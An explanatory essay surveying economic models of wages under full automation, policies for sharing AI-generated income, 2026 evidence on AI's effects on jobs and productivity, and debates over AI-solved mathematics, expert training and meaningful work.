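At first, automation makes workers much better off, because machines are plentiful, people are scarce, and workers can concentrate on the tasks that only people can do. But when machines can do more than about 82% of tasks, too many people compete for the remaining ones and wages start to fall. At 91%, some people have to go back to tasks that machines also do, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns. Wages are then 85% below their peak, even though only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks.

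The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo compares the first row with the last, and in Korinek and Suh's model the wage is the same in those two rows. The collapse in their model is a fall from the peak in the middle rows. Today's workers are also somewhere in the middle, since Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines already did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023. The position of the peak depends on the numbers in the example, so this doesn't mean wages are about to fall. But the possibility of such a fall supports Thompson and colleagues' objection that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

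Whether wages fall suddenly depends on which arrives last, the compute to automate everything or the knowledge of how to do it. If compute arrives last, firms automate tasks gradually, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise throughout. If the knowledge arrives last, workers who can do a task that machines can't yet do earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly. Lichtenberg compares this premium to one in today's building trades, where workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other projects.

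Korinek and Suh also simulate wages and economic growth over time. If machines learn to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Wages also collapse in a scenario where AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. There, they start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

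The speed of automation therefore matters as well as its extent. If some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's numbers imply that wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If firms automate twice as fast, machines take over work more quickly than investors can build up capital, and wages eventually stop growing.

Competition for land and other scarce resources could leave workers worse off than before any automation. Suppose somebody in the place without AI grows $100 worth of food a day and pays $20 in rent. If the owners of robot farms and data centres bid the rent up to $70, that person keeps only $30. Restrepo acknowledges this but notes that total income from wages and land still couldn't fall. The large losses would go to farmers who rent their land, since those who own it pay no rent. Restrepo also expects AI to make more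 land and energy usable, which would limit the damage.

Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about fixed resources. In their model, if 10% of income goes to the owners of these resources and firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, workers have lost their advantage over machines, although some tasks still need people. Technical progress can raise wages. If machines also do research in the model, wages can start to grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects, so their model doesn't show which would be stronger.

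### If physical work stays expensive

Bara changes Restrepo's model so that machines need far more compute for physical work than for mental work. In one example, the economy spends half its income on each kind of work, an hour of physical work takes a machine ten million times as much compute as an hour of mental work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years, and workers' share of income falls from 100% to 50%. It stays there until year 92, when there is enough compute for machines to take over physical work too, and then falls to zero.

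The dates aren't a forecast, since the example has only about half a million full-time workers and its compute figures are guesses. If automating physical work takes a finite amount of compute, however large, growth in compute will eventually make it possible. Workers keep a share of income permanently only if compute stops growing or if machines can never do some essential physical task. The second condition contradicts Restrepo's starting assumption that machines can do everything.

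Workers could even receive nearly all income if people were irreplaceable in some essential task. Bara assumes that mental and physical work are fairly easy to substitute for each other, which keeps each one's share of income constant. If they were harder to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 as in the weak-link models, the irreplaceable workers' share would rise towards 100% as compute grew. Small differences in what machines can do therefore lead to very different wages.

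### Paying for a person

People may also prefer that a person does some of the work, even when a machine could do it just as well. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls the jobs where this matters the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters. Starbucks could easily automate most of its coffee-making, but after trying to run its shops with fewer workers and more machines, it decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

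Imas expects spending on such work to grow as automation makes other things cheap, much as other industries grew while the share of American workers on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. Imas cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to people getting richer and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to the value of one made with AI. This is decent evidence that people see AI products as easy to reproduce. It is weaker evidence about nursing, where patients may want somebody who can feel sympathy for them and usually aren't looking for a nurse no one else can have.

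Trammell objects in a comment on the essay that Imas leaves out new products. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers because they found other things to buy. Trammell gave Patel the example of a medieval Mongolian who can't imagine aeroplanes or video games, and so expects people to tire of yurts, yogurt and horses and spend all their money on singers. AI would probably invent new products much faster than people have.

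This is a strong objection to the idea that workers will keep most of national income, but Imas doesn't claim that. Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. Workers now receive about 60% of income. If the economy became ten times as large and people spent 20% of their income on human work, total wages would more than triple. At 6%, total wages would be the same as today, and at 2% they would fall by two-thirds.

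There is some historical evidence that a fall in workers' share of income can raise their wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that such a fall accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that wages are highest at a certain share, so a fall below that share would reduce wages. Their results come from economies in which machines still needed people, so they are weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do every task.

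Humans might keep some jobs because of law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. But people would have to keep choosing human judges, for example, even after AI had become demonstrably fairer. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, because societies that let AI do more of this work would outcompete the others.

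### Who would own the machines?

In all these models, as in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of machines, land and other property. This would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount. But Lichtenberg cites a warning by Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful investment in financial markets. The richest 1% of American households hold more wealth than the bottom 90%. Bara notes that most AI computers are in the United States and belong to private companies.

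Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. Today, a rich family that keeps buying hammers eventually runs out of people to use them, which makes hammers less valuable and workers more valuable. Machines that don't need workers wouldn't run into this shortage. If they earn 20% a year and a family reinvests half of that, $100,000 grows to almost $12 million in 50 years, while a family with no savings has nothing to reinvest.

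Spending could slow the concentration of wealth. Heirs of rich families have often wasted or given away their money, and Imas expects most people to want to enjoy their wealth eventually. Trammell replies that even if only a few people prefer to keep accumulating wealth, they would own most of the economy after a long time.

Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which workers earn the value of their work. If a few companies controlled most of the compute and influenced the law, they might be able to pay workers less than that.

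### Ways of sharing the income

Sharing income should be easy to afford if the economy grows a lot. If output were ten times as high, a tax of 6% of output would raise as much as all wages today. Sharing would be much harder if AI replaced many workers without making the economy much richer. A firm that replaces a $100,000 employee with a $95,000 AI saves only $5,000, which is far too little to compensate the employee. Imas and Trammell think this situation is unlikely to last, because an AI good enough to replace so many workers would probably also become much cheaper than those workers.

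The simplest proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. If all income goes to the owners of capital, Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a basic income funded by taxes. A negative income tax is similar, but pays people less as they earn more. Either could start helping people soon after it became law. Both need a source of revenue other than taxes on wages, and a government that keeps paying. Imas worries that if people depended on a payment for food and rent, rather than supporting themselves by working as they can now, whoever controlled the payment would have great power over them.

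Governments could instead give people shares in companies, a policy sometimes called universal basic capital. A shareholder has a property right, which is harder to take away than a benefit. Trammell suggests that a government could raise money through a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and buy the shares at their market price, which avoids confiscating any particular company. But shares take years to provide a useful income, and somebody has to choose them. Patel points out that Anthropic could go bankrupt while an unknown robotics company made most of the profits. Buying a little of everything reduces this risk, and Trammell notes that publicly traded companies account for more than 80% of the value of American firms, excluding the smallest.

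Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it. Unlike land, though, data centres have to be built, and a company wouldn't build one if it expected the government to take all the profits. The government would have to leave investors enough profit to keep building, or build the data centres itself.

Taxes on robots or compute involve a similar trade-off. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing AGI systems to harvesting something that grows, such as a forest. Suppose the machines earn a 20% return each year and their owners reinvest whatever the government doesn't take. A 50% tax on that income at first raises twice as much as a 25% tax, but the stock of machines then grows by 10% a year instead of 15%. After about 16 years, the lower tax brings in more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how much weight people give to future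 revenue, and people who have just lost their jobs may want the money sooner.

Owners could also move their machines to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel therefore call for a global tax on capital with higher rates for the rich. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes their claim that this is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The claim depends, among other things, on how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays the tax. The tax would also need almost every country with many data centres to take part, and each would have a reason to stay out.

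A government could try to protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this makes wages grow instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced. Letting automation continue and sharing some of the extra output through taxes would make workers richer than preserving their jobs, provided they could rely on receiving the money.

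Countries that own little of the AI industry have the hardest problem, because they can't tax data centres and companies abroad. Trammell advises them to start buying shares in the global economy now, perhaps through a national investment fund. Imas thinks this would work best if AI turned out like electricity, which made its users far richer than its suppliers. If freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones, companies everywhere could profit from AI, and a country like Nigeria could share in the gains by buying an ordinary global index fund. If most of the profits stay with a few companies that aren't publicly traded, the fund might miss those gains.

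## What has AI done to jobs and productivity so far?

The wage models mostly describe economies in which machines can do nearly everything. Today's AI can do much less, but employers have had chatbots since November 2022, which is long enough to look for effects. If AI replaces people task by task, each occupation should lose jobs roughly in proportion to the share of its tasks that AI can do. If employers still need each worker for the remaining tasks, workers should keep their jobs and spend the saved time on something else. Employment should then hardly change until AI can do almost all of the work.

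Radiology is the standard example of a job that AI has not replaced. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in such short supply that some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. But an ageing population also needs more scans, so radiology alone can't settle whether AI reduces the need for workers.

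### The American job market in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month. It shrank by a million over the year. Official unemployment includes only people who are looking for work, so it could miss workers who lost a job to AI and stopped looking. Even if such workers made up the whole one-million decline, counting them would raise unemployment only to about 4.6%, because the labour force is roughly 170 million people.

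AI probably had little to do with November's loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, while all other employers together added 25,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* suggests that high interest rates and inflation were making employers cautious. Payrolls also vary a lot from month to month, falling by 156,000 in February and rising by 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

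These totals rule out mass displacement, but they are too coarse to show smaller job losses. In June, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, which is too few to detect in the national total.

### Layoffs and building sites

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count misses companies that stop hiring or let teams shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

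Such explanations seem to matter, judging by the monthly numbers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265. A 30-fold drop in five months can't reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace people. The firm's Andy Challenger said in April that AI was taking the money for jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. For example, a company might lay off its marketing team to pay for AI data centres without automating any of the team's work.

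Some of that money pays builders. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. This estimate comes from a model, while the layoff figure is a count of announcements, so the difference between them, 111,000, isn't a measure of how many jobs AI has created. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. Still, the boom is a small example of what the weak-link models predict, which is that spending moves towards work that machines can't yet do.

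Goldman finds that industries that use more AI tend to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. It sees the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman added finance, telecommunications and administrative services in October. This comparison across industries is better evidence than the layoff count because it can reflect jobs that companies never filled. But industries that use a lot of AI also differ in other ways, and some hired unusually many people during the pandemic.

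### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI is replacing workers concerns people companies never hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

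Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to starting levels, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than in the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. But among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not because those workers left or lost their jobs more often than before. Base pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, and found that young workers' employment weakened in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. They found no similar weakening where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

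This fits task-by-task replacement better than anything in the national totals does. It may also fit the idea that some jobs are harder to split into separate tasks than others. A beginner's job may consist mostly of tasks that a firm can easily separate, such as writing a first draft for someone else to check, while an experienced colleague decides what to draft, talks to the client and is responsible for the result.

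Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2% higher (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

### Did AI cause the gap?

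Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Critics have proposed several others, including higher interest rates, remote work and changes in education. To test them, the study compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusts for each factor:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
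|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap and remote work only a little, although other researchers who used online profiles and job adverts found that remote work mattered much more. Adjusting for education halves the gap. In a larger sample of firms that begins in 2021, the same adjustment reduces it to 5.9 points, which could easily be chance. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjusted figure is closer to AI's effect. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

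The timing of the decline gives evidence both for and against AI as the cause. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some later decline was a return to normal. That return was complete by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years. However, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths had already reached 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024, nearly two-thirds of its size in mid-2026. AI could do far less then, so it would be surprising if AI alone had caused such a large gap so early.

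The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error included zero. The survey and ADP's data agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so some of the young people those firms didn't hire may have found similar work at small ones.

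### Denmark

Unlike the American payroll data, data from Denmark can show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out.

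Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, even for people who used them every day. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and kept as many young people as other workplaces did. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

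The workers' answers help explain why so little changed. Of those who saved time with a chatbot, 85% spent it on other tasks in their job. Some also had new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, writing rules for its use or, for teachers, spotting homework that a chatbot had written. In workplaces that actively supported AI, about 17% of users had such tasks. People whose jobs combine many tasks would do much the same if a machine took over one of them.

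The comparison has two weaknesses. First, if AI affects every firm in an occupation, including those that don't use it, comparing users with non-users will miss the effect. A translation agency without chatbots could still stop hiring because its clients have them. Second, the records end in December 2024, before companies had agents that could work for hours on their own, so the study is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, though it is good evidence about early chatbots.

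### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first places where AI replaces people, since much of the work is short, similar conversations. A call costs a company roughly $2 to $10 if a person answers it, and an AI could do it for pennies. But customers strongly prefer to deal with people, and a few well-known companies that dismissed their call-centre workers soon rehired them.

Call centres in the Philippines are still growing. Their trade association reported 1.68 million full-time workers in June, up 4% (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association benefits from reporting good news, and other reports are more cautious. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) finds that revenue from exported services is still rising while employment grows more slowly. *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports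 that the wider outsourcing industry has changed its strategy from adding workers to teaching them AI skills.

AI could be helping the Philippine call-centre industry grow. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade in language, and therefore to trade labour between countries. An earlier AI feature that translated listings raised international exports on eBay by 17.5%. If AI helps a company in Ohio move its calls to Manila, Philippine employment rises and American employment falls, even though a person still answers the phone. Neither growth in the Philippines nor job losses in Ohio would therefore show how many call-centre workers AI has replaced worldwide.

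### Productivity

If AI were letting companies produce much more with the same workers, output per hour should grow unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in American businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, while total hours didn't change. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) suggests that this could explain why employers were hiring so few people while the economy grew.

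One quarter is weak evidence, though. The bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Productivity grew by 2.4% over the whole year, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but the more recent period includes three years before ChatGPT's release.

AI would be hard to see in these figures even if it were already quite useful. Suppose a fifth of workers save one hour of an eight-hour day and use it just as productively as the rest. They get about 14% more done, so output rises by about 2.9%, or 0.7% a year over four years. This assumption is generous, since only 19% of workers saved more than an hour a day even in the Danish workplaces that gave chatbots the most support. An extra 0.7% a year would make people much richer over several decades, but it is about half as large as the bureau's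 revision of a single quarter.

Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, much less than productivity. The wage models predict a falling share when machines replace people, but the share had already fallen considerably before ChatGPT, so the decline alone is weak evidence of AI's effect.

### Why the total effect is still small

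Chicago Booth Review argues that forecasts of job losses often rely too heavily on what AI can do and leave out factors such as whether a firm can separate a task from the rest of the job, whether new tasks appear, and who gains when something becomes cheaper. Expectations for the next few years depend on these factors.

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. Only 25% of American workplaces use AI, according to Goldman, compared with more than 60% in computing and publishing. If slow adoption is the main reason, job losses should spread as other industries catch up, and they should be largest at the firms that use AI most. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations has fallen furthest in the American states that use Claude most, which partly supports this explanation. But in Denmark, workplaces that had already adopted chatbots were similar to the rest, which is evidence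 against it.

Complementary tasks, which AI leaves to people and makes more valuable, better explain the Danish results and the experience of older American workers. If so, employment in most exposed occupations would stay fairly steady for several years while the work changed. But O-ring automation implies we should also expect sudden job losses, in one occupation at a time, after long periods when AI seemed to do no harm.

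Rising demand can increase employment even when AI does much of the work. Suppose AI makes workers q times as productive and the price of their work falls in proportion. Employment then changes by a factor of q^(ε−1), where ε, the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If workers become 50% more productive, employment falls by 18% when ε is 0.5 and rises by 22% when ε is 1.5. Hospitals may want many more scans at a lower price, but few people want to phone their bank more often. If this explanation is right, employment will grow in some occupations exposed to AI and shrink in others, and the growing occupations could start to shrink once customers have as much as they want.

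The last possibility is that the large effects are still to come. Most of the careful evidence concerns chatbots that helped with short tasks, while public models can now do some software tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. Companies find it easier not to hire than to dismiss people, so the first effects would fall on the young. If larger effects are coming, the gap for young workers should keep widening, reach people in their thirties, and begin to show up as layoffs. Goldman already finds that laid-off workers aged 35 and over are having the most trouble.

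In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. To reach even 10% by 2030, unemployment would have to rise six percentage points in less than four years, which has happened only in severe recessions. The employment data so far don't point to such a rise. But if AI doesn't replace workers until it can do nearly all of their tasks, the data might show little change before the losses begin.

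## How would solving problems this way change society?

Employment and income figures leave out much of what people get from work. People learn from trying to solve problems, even when they fail, and they have some power because others need their help. If AI solved one problem after another, people could receive every solution and still lose that learning and power. Premise 4 (that solved problems add up to large gains for people) would then be only partly true. Mathematicians faced this early because AI solved many of their problems in 2026.

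### Answers without understanding

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) to AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark. Tao's signature was notable because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

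The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required a new method. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof and giving talks about it, until students could read it in a textbook, so a solution was a good sign of better understanding. AI can now produce just the solution, and companies often announce it before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

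In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of what people learn while trying to solve a problem. At about 11, Gowers, who later won the Fields Medal, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He began with cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found a similar rule for every other power. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when teachers covered it years later.

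Gowers didn't sign, because he thinks the medallists treat one attitude to mathematics as the right one. Some mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He thinks it's healthy for the subject to have both kinds of mathematician.

The economist Joshua Gans is less sympathetic. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he points out that people can still work on a problem after somebody has solved it. Gowers's story supports this, since Euler had proved the case of cubes two centuries earlier and Gowers didn't know. But few adults would spend three years on a problem whose answer they could look up, and Gans admits that people need the extra incentive. He also notes that nobody lamented when Grigori Perelman solved a Millennium problem on his own in 2002. That comparison is weak, because other mathematicians then spent years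 working through Perelman's proof. They can do that much more easily for one proof than for hundreds released on the same day.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues for valuing the answers themselves. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, but nobody misses the difficulty now that a satellite receiver does it for people with no expertise.

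Medicine supports Nguyen's view. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it reduces pain, and a patient with sepsis cares far more about whether a drug works than about why. The medallists' case is much stronger in pure mathematics, where many answers have no direct use and people want them mostly for the ideas.

### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians had begun to set rules for AI before the Navier–Stokes result. In June, a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The group wants mathematicians to disclose which tools they used and to keep both credit and responsibility with people. In its view, anyone who takes credit for a theorem must also answer for mistakes in it. The group adds that AI models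 often fail to cite the human work they draw on, so authors should make a special effort to find it.

These rules work well when a mathematician uses AI as an assistant, but they are harder to apply when an AI produces a whole proof without any human ideas. Someone can still take responsibility for checking the proof, but crediting that person with the discovery would be misleading.

In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) suggests solving this by giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have received it for proofs. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, would probably welcome such a change. Doğan argues that universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them.

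But judging an explanation is harder than checking a proof, and an AI that matched people at every task could write good explanations too. Credit for explaining might then lose its value, as credit for proving did. People would still need time to understand the mathematics, however well an AI explained it, and universities might have to reward that understanding directly, as they already do with students.

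### Where experts come from

Most professionals learn by doing easy work for somebody more experienced. Jason Furman did this at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, where he wrote memos, followed economic data and helped with speeches. He later ran the council under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI directed by senior economists could easily do 95% of the first job. It couldn't do the second, which was mostly meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. Furman thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did.

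Furman thinks the chair and the junior economist had different tasks, not that the chair was smarter. But he says he would not be the person he is today without the early work and the mentoring that came with it. If the council used AI for all the junior work, it would save money now but have fewer experienced economists to choose from in twenty years.

Each employer has a good reason to do this anyway. Suppose a junior economist costs $80,000 a year in pay and $30,000 in senior colleagues' time, and produces analysis worth $100,000. The employer is in effect paying $10,000 a year for training. If an AI can produce the same analysis for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only $5,000 to the employer, and the cost of training rises to $105,000 a year. The economist can also leave for another employer once trained. Every employer would therefore prefer to hire people someone else has trained.

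The damage would take a long time to appear. For example, a country might have 30,000 radiologists who each work for 30 years after ten years of training. If hospitals stopped taking trainees, the number of radiologists wouldn't fall for ten years, because those already in training would keep qualifying. It would then fall by 1,000 a year. If hospitals noticed the problem in year 12 and immediately took on trainees again, the first would qualify in year 22, by which time the country would have lost 12,000 radiologists.

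A shortage of experienced professionals matters most if people still have to check the AI's work. A computer can check a formal proof without help from mathematicians. But physicians often disagree about which medical advice is better, and a hospital without experienced physicians might not be able to tell whether a new model gives better advice or only sounds more convincing. A hospital that created a permanent shortage of these physicians would limit how well it could use AI.

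AI could also improve training. A trainee radiologist could practise on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses and find out immediately whether each answer was right, which seldom happens on a busy ward. Airline pilots already learn to handle engine failures in simulators, and chess players have learned a great deal from programs that beat them. However, this practice would no longer produce anything a patient needs, so somebody would have to pay for it. Governments already pay for much of doctors' training and could do the same in other fields, provided they acted before the shortage appeared.

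### Less needed, but still employed

A machine can make a job worse even if no one uses it. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, considers workers who value both producing something useful and making a difference by doing the task themselves. If a machine could do the task equally well, the worker's result is just as useful as before, but the worker makes less of a difference because patients or customers could have had the same result anyway.

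In a simple example, a laboratory technician could earn $50 an hour in a job she finds meaningless. Testing blood for sepsis is worth $5 an hour to her because it is useful, and another $10 because patients would be worse off without her, so she accepts $35 an hour from the hospital. A developer then invents a machine that does the same tests for $38 an hour, which is more than she charges. But once the machine exists, patients no longer depend on her, and the $10 falls to perhaps $2. She now wants $43 an hour to stay, which is more than the machine costs.

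The developer can charge the hospital almost $43 an hour for the machine and make nearly $5 an hour in profit. The hospital pays about $8 an hour more than before for the same tests. Together, the developer and the hospital are $3 an hour worse off, because a machine that costs $38 an hour has replaced a worker who was content with $35. In Gans's terms, the developer's return includes the value of the meaning that the invention removes, so an invention can be profitable even when it makes society worse off.

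If the technician already earned $45 under an old contract, she would stay, but she would enjoy the job less, a loss worth $8 an hour to her. Pay, employment and output would not change.

This could also affect the order in which developers automate tasks. Meaningful work often pays less because people accept lower wages to do it, and low wages normally make a task a poor target for automation. In Gans's model, however, developers give extra weight to tasks whose meaning the machine removes, which can lead them to automate the more meaningful, lower-paid task first.

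Gowers describes something close to this loss. His group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models succeeded without those insights, and he says one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared, though he still finds it valuable. But a machine that can step in also has benefits that the example leaves out. The only doctor for fifty miles might be glad to take a holiday knowing that patients would be safe.

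There is little direct evidence on how large the effect is. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a study of twenty European countries in which an almost fivefold increase in robot use between 2005 and 2020 was associated with a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found their job. That is a small change, and it concerns robots that employers had already installed, whereas Gans's effect begins earlier, when workers learn what a machine can do.

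Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India why they value their jobs. About a quarter valued them mainly for the pay. A third mainly wanted purpose, learning or a sense of contributing, and the rest cared more about companionship or status. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary for life to stop. The share was almost the same for people with low and high incomes.

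These answers are hypothetical, and they show that money would satisfy most people. A majority would leave their jobs in exchange for their current salary, and even among those who mainly wanted purpose, the median person would accept 80% of it. But people who thought AI was likely to automate their job would leave for less, and the difference was largest among those who valued purpose or company. They may already feel less needed, which would fit Gans's mechanism. Jacobs warns that the data can't establish the cause, since pessimists might both fear AI more and expect less from an offer.

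*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes the common reply that people can find the same goods outside work, often in better activities. Jacobs's results partly support this, since 57% of the people who valued purpose would volunteer or care for others if they no longer had a job but still had the income. But a volunteer who teaches children to read also wants to make a difference, and an AI tutor could reduce that difference just as it would for a paid teacher. AI is less likely to reduce the value of company and play. People still enjoy chess decades after computers became better at it, because a player who beats a friend doesn't care whether a machine could have done so.

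### Which problems come first

In mathematics, AI companies chose many of the problems. The Leiden working group worries that this may lead researchers to favour questions that suit AI over those that experts consider important. Universities with little money are especially likely to follow the companies' interests. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu raises a similar concern about AI in general. He asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" when people say that a model doesn't serve human objectives.

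Whether anyone works on a practical problem usually depends partly on who can pay. Suppose 100,000 people in rich countries have one disease and would each pay $10,000 for a cure, a total of $1 billion. Ten million people in poor countries have another disease and could each pay $20, a total of $200 million. Finding a cure for either disease costs $350 million, and testing it in patients costs another $150 million. A company will work on the first disease and ignore the second, though the second affects a hundred times as many people.

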